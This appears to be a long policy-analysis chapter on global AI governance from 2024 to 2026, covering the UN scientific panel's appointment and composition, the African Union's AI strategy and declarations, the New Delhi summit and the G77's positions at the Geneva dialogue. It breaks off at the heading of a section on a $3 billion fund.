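The open call ran from the day of the launch to 31 October. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied. The UN's digital office, its telecommunication agency and UNESCO reviewed the applicants, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. Guterres then sent the Assembly 40 names.

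When the General Assembly met on 12 February 2026, the United States requested a recorded vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026) reports that 117 members voted in favour and two, the United States and Paraguay, voted against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members did not vote.

The American representative called the panel and the dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The Republic, a newspaper, quoted another objection, which was to the "non-transparent way" the UN had chosen the panel. That objection has some merit, because three UN bodies helped to reduce 2,600 candidates to 40, and the resolution required the Secretary-General to publish the criteria but not his reasons. The objection about the UN's mandate is harder to reconcile with the fact that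 the United States did not block the panel or the dialogue in August.

Ukraine supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about the Russian expert, who manages a division of the state-owned bank Sberbank. The Group of 77, now chaired by Uruguay, backed the list and regretted that anyone had called a vote. Two of the group's members, Paraguay and Tunisia, did not support it. The UN's summary of the meeting does not include their reasons.

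Counting the nationalities in the United Nations' *Panel Members* by the UN's regional groups gives this distribution:

| Regional group | Member states | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 8 |
| Asia-Pacific | 54 | 10 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 3 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 4 |
| Western Europe and others, with the United States | 29 | 15 |

The Western group has about one expert for every two states, and Africa has one for every seven. Citizens of G77 members hold 17 seats, or 19 with the two Chinese experts. That is just under half of the panel, although these countries make up more than two-thirds of the UN's membership. Developing countries are therefore under-represented if each state counts equally, but very well represented if the measure is where companies build frontier models, since the United States has only two citizens on the panel, the same as Germany.

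Nationality is also a poor guide to where the experts work. Eight of the 40 work at US universities, including citizens of Senegal, Iran, the Philippines and Saint Kitts and Nevis. Of the eight Africans, four work at universities in Europe or North America and one runs a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya. Princeton and ETH Zürich each have two members, the most the affiliation rule allows.

Appointing scientists from developing countries who work in the North can have advantages. A Senegalese scientist at Princeton, for example, may understand both frontier research and what a university in Dakar lacks. But the G77 had wanted the panel to build capacity in the South, and appointing researchers who already have good laboratories in the North does little to achieve this. The panel also includes people from Google DeepMind and Meta, who probably know more about their companies' models than the panel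 could require the companies to disclose.

China urged the new members to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", and Britain asked them to publish their working methods. On 3 March the panel elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate, as co-chairs. They had four months to prepare a report for the first dialogue in Geneva.

### A consultative tier in all but name?

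Every government may speak at the dialogue, and so may companies, researchers and civil society, but time is short. If all 193 UN members spoke for five minutes each, they would need about sixteen hours, or two working days.

Neither the panel nor the dialogue can make rules for frontier developers, and neither has inspectors. The General Assembly decides only who sits on the panel and whether the two bodies continue. The resolution's strictest duties apply to candidates for the panel, who must declare their interests. Developing countries stand to benefit mainly from the panel's evidence, which all governments receive at the same time and which matters most to those with few experts of their own.

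One can reasonably call this an unofficial consultative tier, and the American absence is the best evidence. The United States skipped the launch and voted against the panel without losing any influence over frontier models. If Senegal did the same, it would lose one of its few chances to discuss those models with the most influential states and companies. CSIS judged that the US rejection substantially reduced the dialogue's near-term relevance, which would hardly be true of a forum where all members counted equally.

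The counter-argument is that a body has tiers only if one of them makes the decisions. In the invented assembly of 190 states, Senegal advised a board of twelve, whose rules then kept chips from a Senegalese university. The UN dialogue has no such board, and Senegal and the United States have the same rights in it. In February the United States lost a vote by 117 to 2. If every forum that cannot bind a company counts as a consultative tier, then so does most of the General Assembly's work, and the term becomes too broad to be useful.

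The counter-argument describes the institution accurately, though the critics are right about the world around it. The dialogue would start to work as a lower tier if the leading states wrote rules elsewhere and then cited the dialogue as proof that they had consulted everyone. No such rules existed when the Assembly appointed the panel. The G77's complaints in 2025 also fit the counter-argument better. The group joined the consensus on what it called a "balanced and forward-looking foundation", and it objected to how little the new bodies could do rather than to its rank within them.

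In the consultations planned for 2027, governments have to "agree" on the common understandings. If the co-chairs seek consensus, as is usual at the UN, any government, including those of developing countries, could hold up a text it disliked. Members of a consultative tier lack this power, though it would not allow governments to stop the training of AI models.

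## The African Union's position, July 2024 to mid-2026

On 18 and 19 July 2024, in Accra, African ministers adopted the African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), while negotiators were finalizing the AI provisions of the Global Digital Compact. Most African governments then signed a declaration on AI in Kigali in April 2025, and the African Union's Peace and Security Council issued a communiqué on AI in April 2026. All three texts devote far more space to using AI in Africa than to who should make global rules for it.

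### The Continental AI Strategy

Akana and King'ori point out in *The African Union's Continental AI Strategy* that the Executive Council, which adopted the Strategy, consists of representatives of all 55 member states. Because the Strategy is a policy plan, governments do not ratify it, and each has to turn it into national policy. Binding agreements can take years to come into force. Governments adopted the African Union's treaty on cybersecurity and personal data in 2014, but it took effect only in 2023.

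The idea of a common position goes back to 2019, when African communications ministers met in Sharm El Sheikh and asked for a working group to study "a common African stance on AI". The Strategy that followed has fifteen action areas, including farming, health, schools, start-ups and data. African participation in global AI governance is the fourteenth, and its section takes up less than two of the Strategy's more than sixty pages.

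In that section the African Union complains that developed countries host most of the forums that discuss AI, and that Africa has little presence in them. It says this is because travel is expensive, African officials often do not hear about relevant events, and some discussions are too technical for those who attend. It also mentions the brain drain, because experts from Africa are often at the centre of these meetings. The African membership of the UN's scientific panel later showed the same pattern.

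The African Union mainly asked for fairer and more accessible global governance, with greater African "participation and contribution" when others take decisions that could affect millions of Africans. The reference to decisions matters because a purely consultative seat offers no formal part in them. But the request was mild, seeking only more participation than before, whereas five months earlier the G77 had asked for "full and equal participation" in decisions about recommendations on AI. The African Union did not ask for a vote, a share of seats or a veto.

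Africans could carry out most of the remedies themselves. The African Union Commission, the African Union's executive arm, would run a coordination mechanism for member states and regional bodies. It would also train diplomats, publicise AI events and organise workshops to agree on common positions before major meetings. Member states would bid to host such meetings. These measures would help Senegal make better use of a consultative seat, but would not give it decision-making power.

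The Strategy also includes a "multi-tiered governance approach", by which the African Union means governing AI within Africa at national and regional levels. This is unrelated to tiered proposals for frontier AI.

### One reference to existential risk

The African Union mentions existential risk only once, when it says it wants its Commission to lead Africa's participation in global debates on AI governance and on "future planetary and existential risks of AI". It does not define these risks, say how likely they are or propose any rule to reduce them. This mention does not show which side the African Union would take in those debates.

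The term "frontier AI" appears only in the web address of a source, a paper that Britain published shortly before the Bletchley Park summit. The African Union cites the paper for a list of threats from generative AI, which covers cyberattacks and fraud, synthetic media that erode trust in democracy, and the use of AI in critical infrastructure and military systems. Its own list of the main risks to Africa is broader:

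- environmental harm, such as emissions, water use and electronic waste;
- bias and breaches of privacy;
- lost jobs, wider gender gaps and unequal access to AI;
- damage to African values, including the misuse of indigenous knowledge and the erosion of national sovereignty by technologies developed elsewhere.

The last item is about power as well as harm. A government that fears losing sovereignty to foreign systems has reason to want a say over the companies that build them, even if it is not worried about human extinction.

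A little-noticed African Union proposal comes close to the licensing schemes that designers of tiered regimes have in mind. It calls for an independent regional ethics board to review applications from research groups that plan to develop "novel, large-scale AI systems" with significant potential effects on African societies. A frontier model used by millions of Africans would fit that description. However, the African Union does not explain why a laboratory in California would apply, or what would happen if it ignored the board. The board could probably review only projects that depended on African funding, data or permission.

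The Strategy also covers military AI, which the Compact leaves out and governments discuss separately at the UN. It warns that systems that wrongly predict a conflict could prompt rival states to escalate. The African Union admits that African countries have played little part in talks on military AI. In May 2026 the Stimson Center's *Priorities for Africa* still recommended that the African Union join the UN's discussions on lethal autonomous weapons.

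### The Kigali declaration

The Global AI Summit on Africa, held in Kigali, produced a declaration dated 4 April 2025. The text in AI Expo Africa's *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists 54 signatories: 52 countries, the African Union itself and Smart Africa, an alliance that promotes digital development. DR Congo and Tanzania are the only African members of the UN not on the list.

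The African Union signed the declaration, but none of its decision-making bodies produced it. The Star's *Milestone as Qhala launches Africa AI declaration at global summit* (2025) reports that the company Qhala, Smart Africa and a Rwandan technology centre facilitated it, and that the Gates Foundation supported the launch. Ministers and officials signed a series of commitments that begin "We shall". Nearly the whole continent supports the declaration, but it is a political promise, with no procedure for ratification or enforcement.

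The signatories concentrated on their own institutions and did not ask for seats in any global body. They endorsed an African scientific panel to advise African policymakers and an Africa AI Council to help shape the continent's position in "the global AI economy". They also promised computing infrastructure in every region, an "Africa-first" approach to buying AI, and a $60 billion fund. That is 600 times the amount negotiators removed from the Compact, and about a fifth of what private investors put into American AI in 2025. The money was to come from public, private and philanthropic sources, but the declaration does not give each source's share.

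In the preamble, the signatories "have regard" to the outcomes of the AI summits at Bletchley Park, Seoul and Paris, and call them "foundational". Of the 52 governments, 49 had not signed at Bletchley. The General Assembly's March 2024 resolution had avoided naming such groups, but in Kigali African governments chose to cite the summits. A defender of tiers could fairly point to this as evidence that countries sometimes accept rules or principles they had no part in writing, though it does not bind the signatories to anything.

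The declaration does not mention the Biden administration's tiered rule on advanced chips, which had been issued less than three months earlier and put most African countries in the second tier. The rule was the closest thing to a real tiered regime that African governments had faced. They may have preferred to discuss it privately with Washington, or thought the new administration would drop it. In the declaration, they promised their own computing centres but did not address export controls, which could leave those centres short of chips.

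### The Peace and Security Council's communiqué

The Peace and Security Council, the African Union's standing body for preventing and resolving conflicts, has fifteen elected member states. Their ministers met on 16 April 2026 to discuss AI, in a meeting chaired by Ethiopia's foreign minister. The Council's *Communiqué* (2026) has more formal authority than the Kigali declaration, because African Union member states have agreed to carry out the Council's decisions. But the Council used this authority sparingly. It gave instructions to the Commission, while most of its points on global governance only "underscore" or "emphasise" something.

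The Council called for inclusive and representative governance frameworks and stressed the need "to strengthen African participation in global norm-setting processes". African states would do this by coordinating their positions and engaging strategically in multilateral forums. Taking part in norm-setting is closer to making rules than attending a debate is, but the ministers, like the Executive Council in 2024, did not say whether participation had to include a vote.

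They were more ambitious about technology. They wanted Africa to "shape and control" its own AI, and supported industrial policies that include technology transfer and "disclosure of source code to ensure digital catchup". Frontier developers would strongly resist disclosing source code. The designers of tiered regimes might too, since some of them want few officials to see how a leading model works. Source code alone would not be enough to reproduce a frontier model. A country would also need the model's weights (the numbers set during training) and the computers to run it.

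The Council raised cybercrime, disinformation, violations of privacy and the weaponisation of AI. It did not mention frontier models or loss of human control over them, though it endorsed "meaningful human control", a principle from the debate on autonomous weapons. It also asked the Commission to speed up an African fund for AI and to finish a Common African Position on AI's effects on peace, security, democracy and development, which was still incomplete seven years after the meeting in Sharm El Sheikh.

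In *From Optimism to AI Realism*, Dersso and Habu (2026) see the meeting as the start of a more sober approach. They contrast it with the Council's first meeting on AI, in June 2024, when members were enthusiastic about AI's contribution to peace and development. They think the Council should now examine autonomous weapons, environmental costs, automation and surveillance more closely. Frontier AI as such is not on their list, which suggests the Council was not alone in giving it a low priority.

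| | Continental AI Strategy, July 2024 | Africa Declaration, April 2025 | Communiqué, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who adopted it | Executive Council, representing all 55 members | 52 countries, the African Union and Smart Africa | Peace and Security Council, with 15 members |
| Legal weight | Policy plan for governments to turn into national policy | Political declaration | Formal decision, with instructions mainly for the Commission |
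| Request on representation | More participation in and contribution to decisions | No explicit request for a role in global rule-making | Stronger participation in global norm-setting |
| Catastrophic risk | One reference to "existential risks" | General reference to risks | Weapons and misuse, but not loss of control over frontier models |

### What African states could bargain with

The African Union has belonged to the G20 since September 2023, which gives African governments a collective seat in a group that includes the United States and China. The G20 works by consensus, so the African Union can formally block decisions, which members of a consultative tier could not do. In the Strategy, the African Union proposes using the seat to form partnerships and narrow the technological gap, but does not mention using it to block rules it dislikes.

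The African Union's size matters more at the UN, where 54 of its members hold 28 per cent of the votes in the General Assembly. If every country voted, 65 votes would defeat a proposal that needed a two-thirds majority, so a united Africa would need only eleven allies. The African Group found far more than that when it moved to set aside Russia's amendment to the Pact for the Future. But this advantage depends on each state having a vote. On a board of twelve, Africa might have one or two seats, and the bloc's size would matter only in deciding who filled them.

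Minerals give African countries leverage outside any forum. The African Observatory on Responsible AI's *Submission to the UN Call for Written Input* describes Africa as a source of critical minerals that AI systems rely on, and asks for fair wages, safe working conditions and action on child labour in mining. It does not suggest restricting exports, which would be difficult to organise. DR Congo mines more cobalt than any other country, yet it is one of the two states missing from the Kigali list. Exporting countries would also lose income immediately, while their customers could use up stocks or look for other suppliers.

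Africa's data may give its governments even less leverage. The continent has more than 1.4 billion people, about half of them online, and developers need recordings and texts in African languages for their models to work well there. Governments could attach conditions to health records or public archives. But the African Union concedes that a handful of companies already have access to most of the data on Africans, so governments cannot bargain with that data.

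### What weakens the bloc

African countries don't have similar enough AI laws to negotiate easily as a bloc. In 2024 the African Union counted six members with a stand-alone AI strategy: Algeria, Benin, Egypt, Mauritius, Rwanda and Senegal. By June 2026 more than a dozen African states had adopted national policies, and Kenya and Ethiopia had tabled draft AI laws, according to allAfrica's *AI Regulation in Africa* (2026). Most of the African Union's 55 members still had no national policy to bring to a common negotiation.

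This could cause problems under Trager and colleagues' certification scheme, which would judge each state separately. If Rwanda passed and a neighbour failed, Rwanda would have to restrict trade with that neighbour, despite the free-trade area that African governments are building. A shared regulator might solve the problem if the certifying organisation agreed to certify a group of countries together. African governments would have good reason to ask for this before the standards were final, since few of them could afford to build a competent regulator alone.

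The African Union's own institutions are also badly coordinated. The Commission has its strategy, the development agency published a separate AI roadmap in February 2025, the Peace and Security Council is waiting for its common position, and the Kigali signatories placed their AI Council under Smart Africa. Dersso and Habu warn of fragmented policy within the Union and call for one framework for all its bodies. In February 2026 heads of state named Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, as the organisation's Champion for AI and Digital Health. Horn Review's *Artificial Intelligence, Data Sovereignty and the African Union* questions whether there are institutions that can turn his leadership into binding policy.

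Small delegations make the problem worse, because a ministry with two people working on AI can't follow the UN, the G20 and technical standards bodies at once. Holding more meetings in the global South, such as India's February 2026 summit, may lower some costs, but flights within and from Africa are expensive and officials still need time to prepare.

In 2023 Africa had 1.8 per cent of the world's larger data centres, and the African Union estimated that only about a tenth of the continent's demand was being met. Tech Policy Press' *Africa Is Writing AI Rules Faster Than the World Notices* argues that influence over regulation tends to follow market size and control of infrastructure, and that African states depend on foreign companies for cloud services and data centres. A regulator that threatened to ban a major provider might therefore put its own government's services at risk.

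In *Strategic paradox*, Turobov (2025) examined 99 African Union policy documents and public statements from 2017 to 2024, and concluded that the organisation sets out its ambitions before "the material conditions exist to sustain" them. According to iAfrica (2026), a report by the Lawyers Hub, a Kenyan policy group, found that Africa's regulatory capacity had grown significantly but had not brought meaningful influence over global rules. The group recommends a regulatory dialogue between the African Union and the EU, and a $200 million fund for African AI governance. It worked with France's public development bank, which may help explain why it recommends a dialogue with the EU.

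### Ideas, binding rules or money

In *Towards a Fourth Digital Empire?*, an article on the German international-law site Völkerrechtsblog, Spiniello (2026) thinks the usual picture of digital power makes it hard to see whether the African Union can influence global rules without controlling the technology. That picture, from the legal scholar Anu Bradford, has three "digital empires": the United States, which relies on private companies; China, which combines state direction with industrial capacity; and the EU, which relies largely on regulation. Other countries appear in it mainly as recipients of American platforms, Chinese equipment or European rules.

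Spiniello accepts much of this account, including that legal influence depends on material relationships, such as access to a valuable market or the cost of changing suppliers. But she argues that some ideas come from outside the most powerful jurisdictions. She treats the Continental AI Strategy as one part of a larger African framework that also covers data, cybersecurity and freedom of expression. Such a framework can help African governments agree on priorities and coordinate before international negotiations reach their final stages. She is concerned with how the African Union can influence norms when participation is formally broad but control over infrastructure, agendas and concepts remains concentrated, and she does not claim that it has become a fourth empire.

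Timing is the most useful part of this argument, because negotiators can often change a first draft more easily than a fifth. In the case of the Compact, the African Union adopted its Strategy after most of the bargaining over AI was over. Coordination is necessary for influence but doesn't prove it. To show influence, researchers would need to find a distinctive African proposal that other governments first resisted and then accepted. The "common understandings" that governments are due to negotiate in 2027 will be a fairer test, because African governments have known about them since August 2025.

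In Research ICT Africa's *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans*, Elizabeth Orembo warns that without a binding common structure, built on the Continental AI Strategy, African governments "will continue to negotiate individually with dominant regulatory blocs". A large power could break up a common position by offering one country a data centre and another a trade deal. Orembo wants African laws and regional frameworks to govern cooperation on data, minerals, labour and infrastructure, instead of bilateral deals made under pressure. She also asks governments to set up independent oversight at home, because many governments both use AI and regulate it.

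The African Observatory on Responsible AI agrees that weak continental mandates are a serious problem, but would rather strengthen existing bodies than create new regional instruments. It asks more of the UN, including minimum standards for AI that are "globally acceptable and enforceable", red lines based on human rights, and a fund for computing power in the Global South. It also wants money for travel and meetings in African cities, so that participation goes beyond "symbolic inclusion".

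These requests do not fit perfectly with the Observatory's advice that the UN dialogue avoid "granular, prescriptive rules", since a standard needs some detail before anyone can enforce it. The Observatory's best practical idea is a public record of whose input shaped the final decisions. Senegal could then show whether a body had used its advice, and researchers could cite evidence instead of making general complaints about voice.

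All three accounts treat participation as insufficient, but Spiniello's argument supports early agreement on ideas, Orembo's supports binding African rules, and the Observatory's supports global standards backed by funding. Orembo's warning seems the most urgent, because early coordination achieves little if governments can be bought off one at a time, and the Observatory's standards would depend on the UN, whose largest contributor rejects the organization's role in governing AI. However, neither research group speaks for the African Union. The Observatory's consultation included an official from Uganda's data protection office and an employee of Meta.

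### An answer to tiered proposals?

None of the three African texts mentions a tiered proposal for frontier AI. The African Union has neither accepted nor rejected a consultative seat, and it has not criticized such a seat as voice without power. Its position can only be inferred from its principles, which support some inferences better than others.

The Strategy's request for more participation in decisions is hard to reconcile with a tiered system in which only the United States and China decide. It would fit better with a board on which Africa had several voting seats. The African Union wants technology transfer and computing power, so Ho and colleagues' plan for a body to share advanced systems with poorer societies would also appeal to it, provided that access did not create a new form of dependence. A rule denying chips to uncertified countries would conflict with almost everything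 African governments promised in Kigali about building their own infrastructure.

It is much less clear what the African Union would say about licences for the largest training runs. No African company is close to needing one, so many governments might be content to leave others to comply with the requirement, but they might equally insist on a vote because their citizens would bear part of the risk. The texts also do not settle whether African governments would accept international inspectors in their data centres or a single African Union seat in place of seats for individual countries.

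If the African Union held a single seat on a board that asked for a decision within a week, its delegate would need a position that 55 governments had already agreed on, or permission to act without one. The unfinished Common African Position could partly meet this need, although its subject is peace, security, democracy and development. Meanwhile, each government could answer for itself. When calls to control frontier AI grew louder in September 2026, Kenya, South Africa, Nigeria and DR Congo took different positions.

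## The New Delhi summit and the Geneva dialogue, February to September 2026

India opened the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi on 16 February 2026, four days after the General Assembly appointed the UN's scientific panel on AI. The summit ran until 20 February and was the first in the series begun at Bletchley Park to be held in a developing country. Governments met again in Geneva on 6 and 7 July for the first session of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Developing countries had a large part in setting both agendas, but neither meeting produced any decisions about frontier models.

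### The summit in New Delhi

More than half a million people attended the summit in person, and delegations represented over a hundred countries and international organisations, according to a May policy brief by Aishwarya Narayanan, a lawyer in New Delhi, and Danish, an official at the South Centre. The South Centre published the brief as their views rather than its own. By March, 92 countries had signed the New Delhi Declaration, compared with 28 at Bletchley.

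The signatories listed seven themes for cooperation, beginning with "democratising AI resources" and including science, skills, social inclusion and efficient systems. They also took note of several voluntary schemes, such as a charter on access to basic AI resources and a shared library of tools and benchmarks for trustworthy AI. Governments that "take note" of a document acknowledge it without promising to act on it. Still, much of the list matches what the G77 had been requesting since 2023.

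Frontier safety, the whole subject of the Bletchley summit, now came under one of seven themes, "secure and trusted AI". In Seoul in 2024, leading developers had agreed to set thresholds beyond which they would consider a model's risks intolerable. In New Delhi, companies instead made two promises, called the Frontier AI Impact Commitments. They promised to improve understanding of how people use AI, so that policymakers have data, and to strengthen tests of how well AI systems work across languages and cultures. Neither promise deals with dangerous capabilities or lets outsiders inspect a model.

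Better language tests could make models safer, because safeguards that work in English may fail in Wolof. But the promises are voluntary, and according to the South Centre brief, companies are expected to report on them through existing channels such as the G7's Hiroshima framework. Companies would therefore report through a system that rich countries created, although a developing country hosted the summit and chose its themes.

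The change of subject also had a drawback for poorer countries. A summit that hardly discusses how to control the most capable models does little for a government that wants a say over them, even if it reflects that government's other priorities well.

### Few African signatures

Only eleven of the 92 signatories were African. Lillian Nalwoga, writing for CIPESA, a Ugandan internet-policy group, reports that only two African countries, Mauritius and Seychelles, were represented by their leaders, while Rwanda, Kenya, Egypt and Togo sent ministers. She says African civil society, academics and business leaders were also largely missing from the important sessions. She suggests that either the organisers had not consulted Africans enough or the agenda did not match African priorities.

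The second explanation seems weaker. Ten months earlier in Kigali, 52 African governments had made promises about computing power, skills and data that would have fitted easily into the New Delhi themes. Nalwoga mentions limited travel budgets and poor coordination at home, which could explain many of the missing signatures even if those governments agreed with the text. There were also more African signatories than at Bletchley (eleven against three), and Rwanda co-chaired the New Delhi summit's working group on human capital.

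Her figures raise a problem for one of the South Centre brief's recommendations. Narayanan and Danish want later sessions of the UN dialogue held in the Global South, partly because of the visas and logistics involved in travelling to Geneva and New York, and they call New Delhi a successful pilot. But a venue in the South helps nearby countries most. For African delegations, a flight to India may be no cheaper than one to Switzerland, and many African countries already have embassies in Geneva.

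### What the G77 wanted from Geneva

Preparations for the dialogue had begun a month before the summit. On 13 January the Group of 77 told the co-chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, that governments' priorities should be central to the outcome. It said the format, location and participation should also reflect an intergovernmental focus. The group wanted finance, capacity-building and technology transfer to accompany any discussion of rules, "in particular from developed to developing countries". Under that wording, China would be expected to contribute little, because it considers itself a developing country.

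The co-chairs consulted governments again in New Delhi during the summit, which many officials from poorer countries were already attending. They then proposed four clusters of topics: the opportunities and implications of AI; bridging AI divides; safe, secure and trustworthy AI; and human rights and human oversight.

On 8 April the Group of 77 accepted the clusters but asked for many additions. Uruguay, speaking for the group, first asked what progress the co-chairs and the UN secretariat had made on the travel support provided for in the 2025 resolution on the dialogue. The group asked them to keep avoiding simultaneous sessions, because many G77 delegations are small. It also wanted a longer, undivided session for governments and more time with the panel's experts, and asked about interpretation and how delegations would register to speak.

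The group found several subjects missing or poorly covered. It asked for a stronger link with the UN's development goals and for discussion of finance, including a proposed Global Fund on AI. It raised the energy and water that data centres use, and the minerals that often come from the South. It also wanted to discuss AI's effects on jobs, the accountability of technology companies, equitable participation in AI governance, the UN's central role, and the effects of sanctions.

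A month later, on 8 May, the Group of 77 was more outspoken about power, complaining that a few countries and corporations, mainly in the North, controlled data, infrastructure and computing power. It argued that "voluntary approaches alone are insufficient to address systemic risks", although the harms it then named were discrimination, bias and exclusion rather than a loss of control over frontier models. It also insisted that developing countries participate in "standard-setting and decision-making processes", and rejected any approach that "excludes the majority of the world's population".

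In these sentences the group comes close to answering the tiered proposals, although it was not discussing any of them. In the hypothetical assembly where Senegal advised a board of twelve, a defender of the board could truthfully claim that it excluded nobody, but would find it much harder to show that Senegal took part in decision-making. The group did not specify a vote, a veto or a number of seats, so an offer of two board seats to Africa could still open a negotiation.

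Five days later the Group of 77 said it wanted national rules on AI to be compatible, but opposed using compatibility to "impose standards that many countries may lack the capacity to implement". This objection bears on certification schemes such as Trager and colleagues', under which countries without that capacity could lose trade. Help with enforcement would meet only part of the objection, because the group also believes there is "no one-size-fits-all model for AI governance".

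In its 13 May statement, the group also repeated its demand for technology transfer "on concessional and preferential terms", which it had failed to secure in the Compact talks. It pointed out that none of the clusters covered the environment, although it had first asked for this five weeks earlier.

### Two days in July

Delegations from 163 countries came to Geneva, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. They included more than 60 ministers, and over 3,000 people took part in total, from governments, companies, universities and campaign groups. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of more than 170 countries and 4,200 participants. The UN uses 163, which means that about thirty of its members sent nobody.

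Secretary-General Guterres opened the session by appealing for worldwide controls on AI and wider access to it (UNOG Newsroom, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*). The United States, which had stayed away from the 2025 launch, sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes this as participation "at the working level" and reports that Strickland stressed adoption and economic growth.

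Tammsaar had hoped that Geneva would be "AI's San Francisco moment", according to IT-Online, a South African news site. Governments negotiated the UN Charter in San Francisco in 1945, but they had no text to negotiate in Geneva. Still, López told reporters that many member states had been "eager to finally have a say in artificial intelligence governance", according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

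The timetable limited how much each government could say. eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists two hours for the first part of the governmental session, enough for 24 speeches of five minutes each. The panel had one hour to present its report. That afternoon, the sessions on AI's opportunities and on AI divides ran at the same time, although the G77 had asked the co-chairs to avoid overlaps. The group's statement of 8 May had been about these two clusters, and a country with a single delegate could attend only one.

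The group did better on smaller points. In June, López and Tammsaar (2026), in *Co-chairs' letter*, explained how governments could put their names on the speakers' list. The United Nations invited ministers and other senior figures to help lead the thematic discussions, which answered the group's question about whether member states would co-chair them. The dialogue's website also had a page on participation support. Some people from poorer countries found money elsewhere. Santosh Sidgel of Digital Rights Nepal attended with help from a project that the Global Network Initiative runs with a research centre in Delhi, as he explains in Sidgel (2026), *Can the majority world keep up in the AI race?*

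### The panel's evidence on concentration

The scientific panel's preliminary report covers subjects from AI's technical progress to child safety. In its best-known figures on concentration, reported by Tanner and colleagues, the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15 per cent. Europe, Japan, the Gulf states, India and the rest of the world share the remaining 10 per cent.

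The panel also looked at who makes decisions about AI. *Advancing AI Governance through Practical, Contextualized Policy Ideas* (Hickok, Kakkar and Pielemeier, 2026) summarises its findings. Companies decide what data to train on, how to handle safety, when to deploy a model and who may use it, largely outside public oversight. Dozens of governance measures exist, but a few jurisdictions account for most of them, and the measures rely heavily on cooperation from the companies they are supposed to control. Outside a few powerful countries, AI safety institutes have barely begun to develop.

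These findings support critics of consultative seats by confirming that most governments have no part in important decisions. They also support the designers' case for a small deciding tier, since two countries have 90 per cent of the large-scale computing power. The panel did not choose between these conclusions, and its co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise its evidence.

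The panel also found that AI agents' capacity for software tasks was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lagged behind. At that rate, agents' capacity would grow roughly three- to sixfold between the Geneva session and the next one, in May 2027. A forum that meets once a year may therefore discuss evidence about models that companies have already replaced.

### The group declares the architecture built

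In its speech in Geneva, the Group of 77 welcomed the report as scientific confirmation of concerns that developing countries had raised all along. The group cited the concentration of computing power, data, models and expertise, and the uneven capacity to govern AI, but not the report's finding that companies make the critical decisions.

"We have built the architecture," the group declared, and the next challenge was implementation. It proposed four priorities:

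- making capacity-building a permanent part of international cooperation, with support for universities, regulators and research centres as well as training courses;
- putting voluntary ways of financing it into operation;
- using the dialogue to arrange partnerships and technical cooperation;
- connecting the work of the panel, the dialogue and UN agencies.

The speech was milder than the May statements. The group still warned against governance "shaped only by those who already possess the greatest technological capabilities", but did not repeat its demand for a part in decision-making and standard-setting or its criticism of voluntary approaches. It also did not mention sanctions or restrictions on technology. Leaving these points out of a ceremonial speech doesn't withdraw them, but the choice shows which requests 130 governments were willing to put first in front of ministers and companies.

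Governments more broadly shared those priorities. The co-chairs had collected more than 1,500 written submissions before the session. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments were the only kind of contributor to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The ranking combines rich and poor governments, so it does not show how far developing countries alone preferred capacity to safety. But it suggests that a proposal offering poorer governments only protection from frontier risks would not give them what they want most.

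### What reached the Co-Chairs' Summary

López and Tammsaar published their 18-page summary on 8 September. It does not bind any government. Its main findings are four "areas of emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out.

The table compares the four areas of convergence with the G77's requests. "Adopted" means the co-chairs included the point in an area of convergence, "noted" means they included only a weaker or more general version, and "absent" means none of the four areas covers it. An absent request may still appear elsewhere in the 18 pages as the view of some participants.

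| G77 request | Result | In the four areas of convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity-building at the centre | Adopted | Countries should build "capacity, not access alone" |
| A stronger link with development | Adopted | AI holds promise for sustainable development |
| Action on gaps in computing power, data and skills | Adopted | These gaps shape which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI |
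| Finance, including a Global Fund | Noted | "Sustained investment", with no mention of a fund |
| Technology transfer on preferential terms | Noted | "Access to relevant technologies and resources" |
| A central UN role | Noted | The UN is a "distinctive convening platform" |
| Compatible rules without a single model | Noted | "Inclusive and interoperable approaches" |
| AI's effects on jobs | Noted | A general reference to economic implications |
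| A part in standard-setting and decision-making | Absent | Cooperation, but nothing on who makes the rules |
| Accountability of technology companies | Absent | Companies appear only among those that cannot govern AI alone |
| Environmental costs | Absent | None |
| Effects of sanctions and technology restrictions | Absent | None |
| Travel support | Absent | None |

The group did well on issues where no particular party would have to give anything up. Every government can agree that poor countries need more skills and computers as long as no one has to say who will pay. Accountability would place demands on companies, and a discussion of sanctions would have been uncomfortable for Washington. The co-chairs needed both the companies and Washington to stay in the dialogue. The Compact negotiations similarly produced more agreement on capacity-building than on the terms for transferring technology.

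Sidgel heard little discussion of AI's environmental impact, which is harder to explain this way because many rich countries also care about it. Guterres even urged in Geneva that all AI data centres run on renewable energy by 2030. The subject may have received little attention because no cluster covered it, as the G77 had warned in May. The panel is preparing a separate brief on AI and the environment, so the subject could return in 2027.

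One of the four areas is the protection of children from AI, which the G77's statements hardly mentioned. The group had mentioned human rights in May, but Hickok and colleagues credit civil society with pressing for their prominence in Geneva. The co-chairs evidently listened to more than governments, which may please campaigners but makes the result less intergovernmental than the group had asked for in January.

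Deeper disagreement remained over institutions. In their summary, the co-chairs acknowledged that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance" (quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI*, 2026). The tiered proposals concern institutional forms, so the summary doesn't show whether developing countries have accepted or refused a body with a small deciding tier.

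### The $3 billion fund

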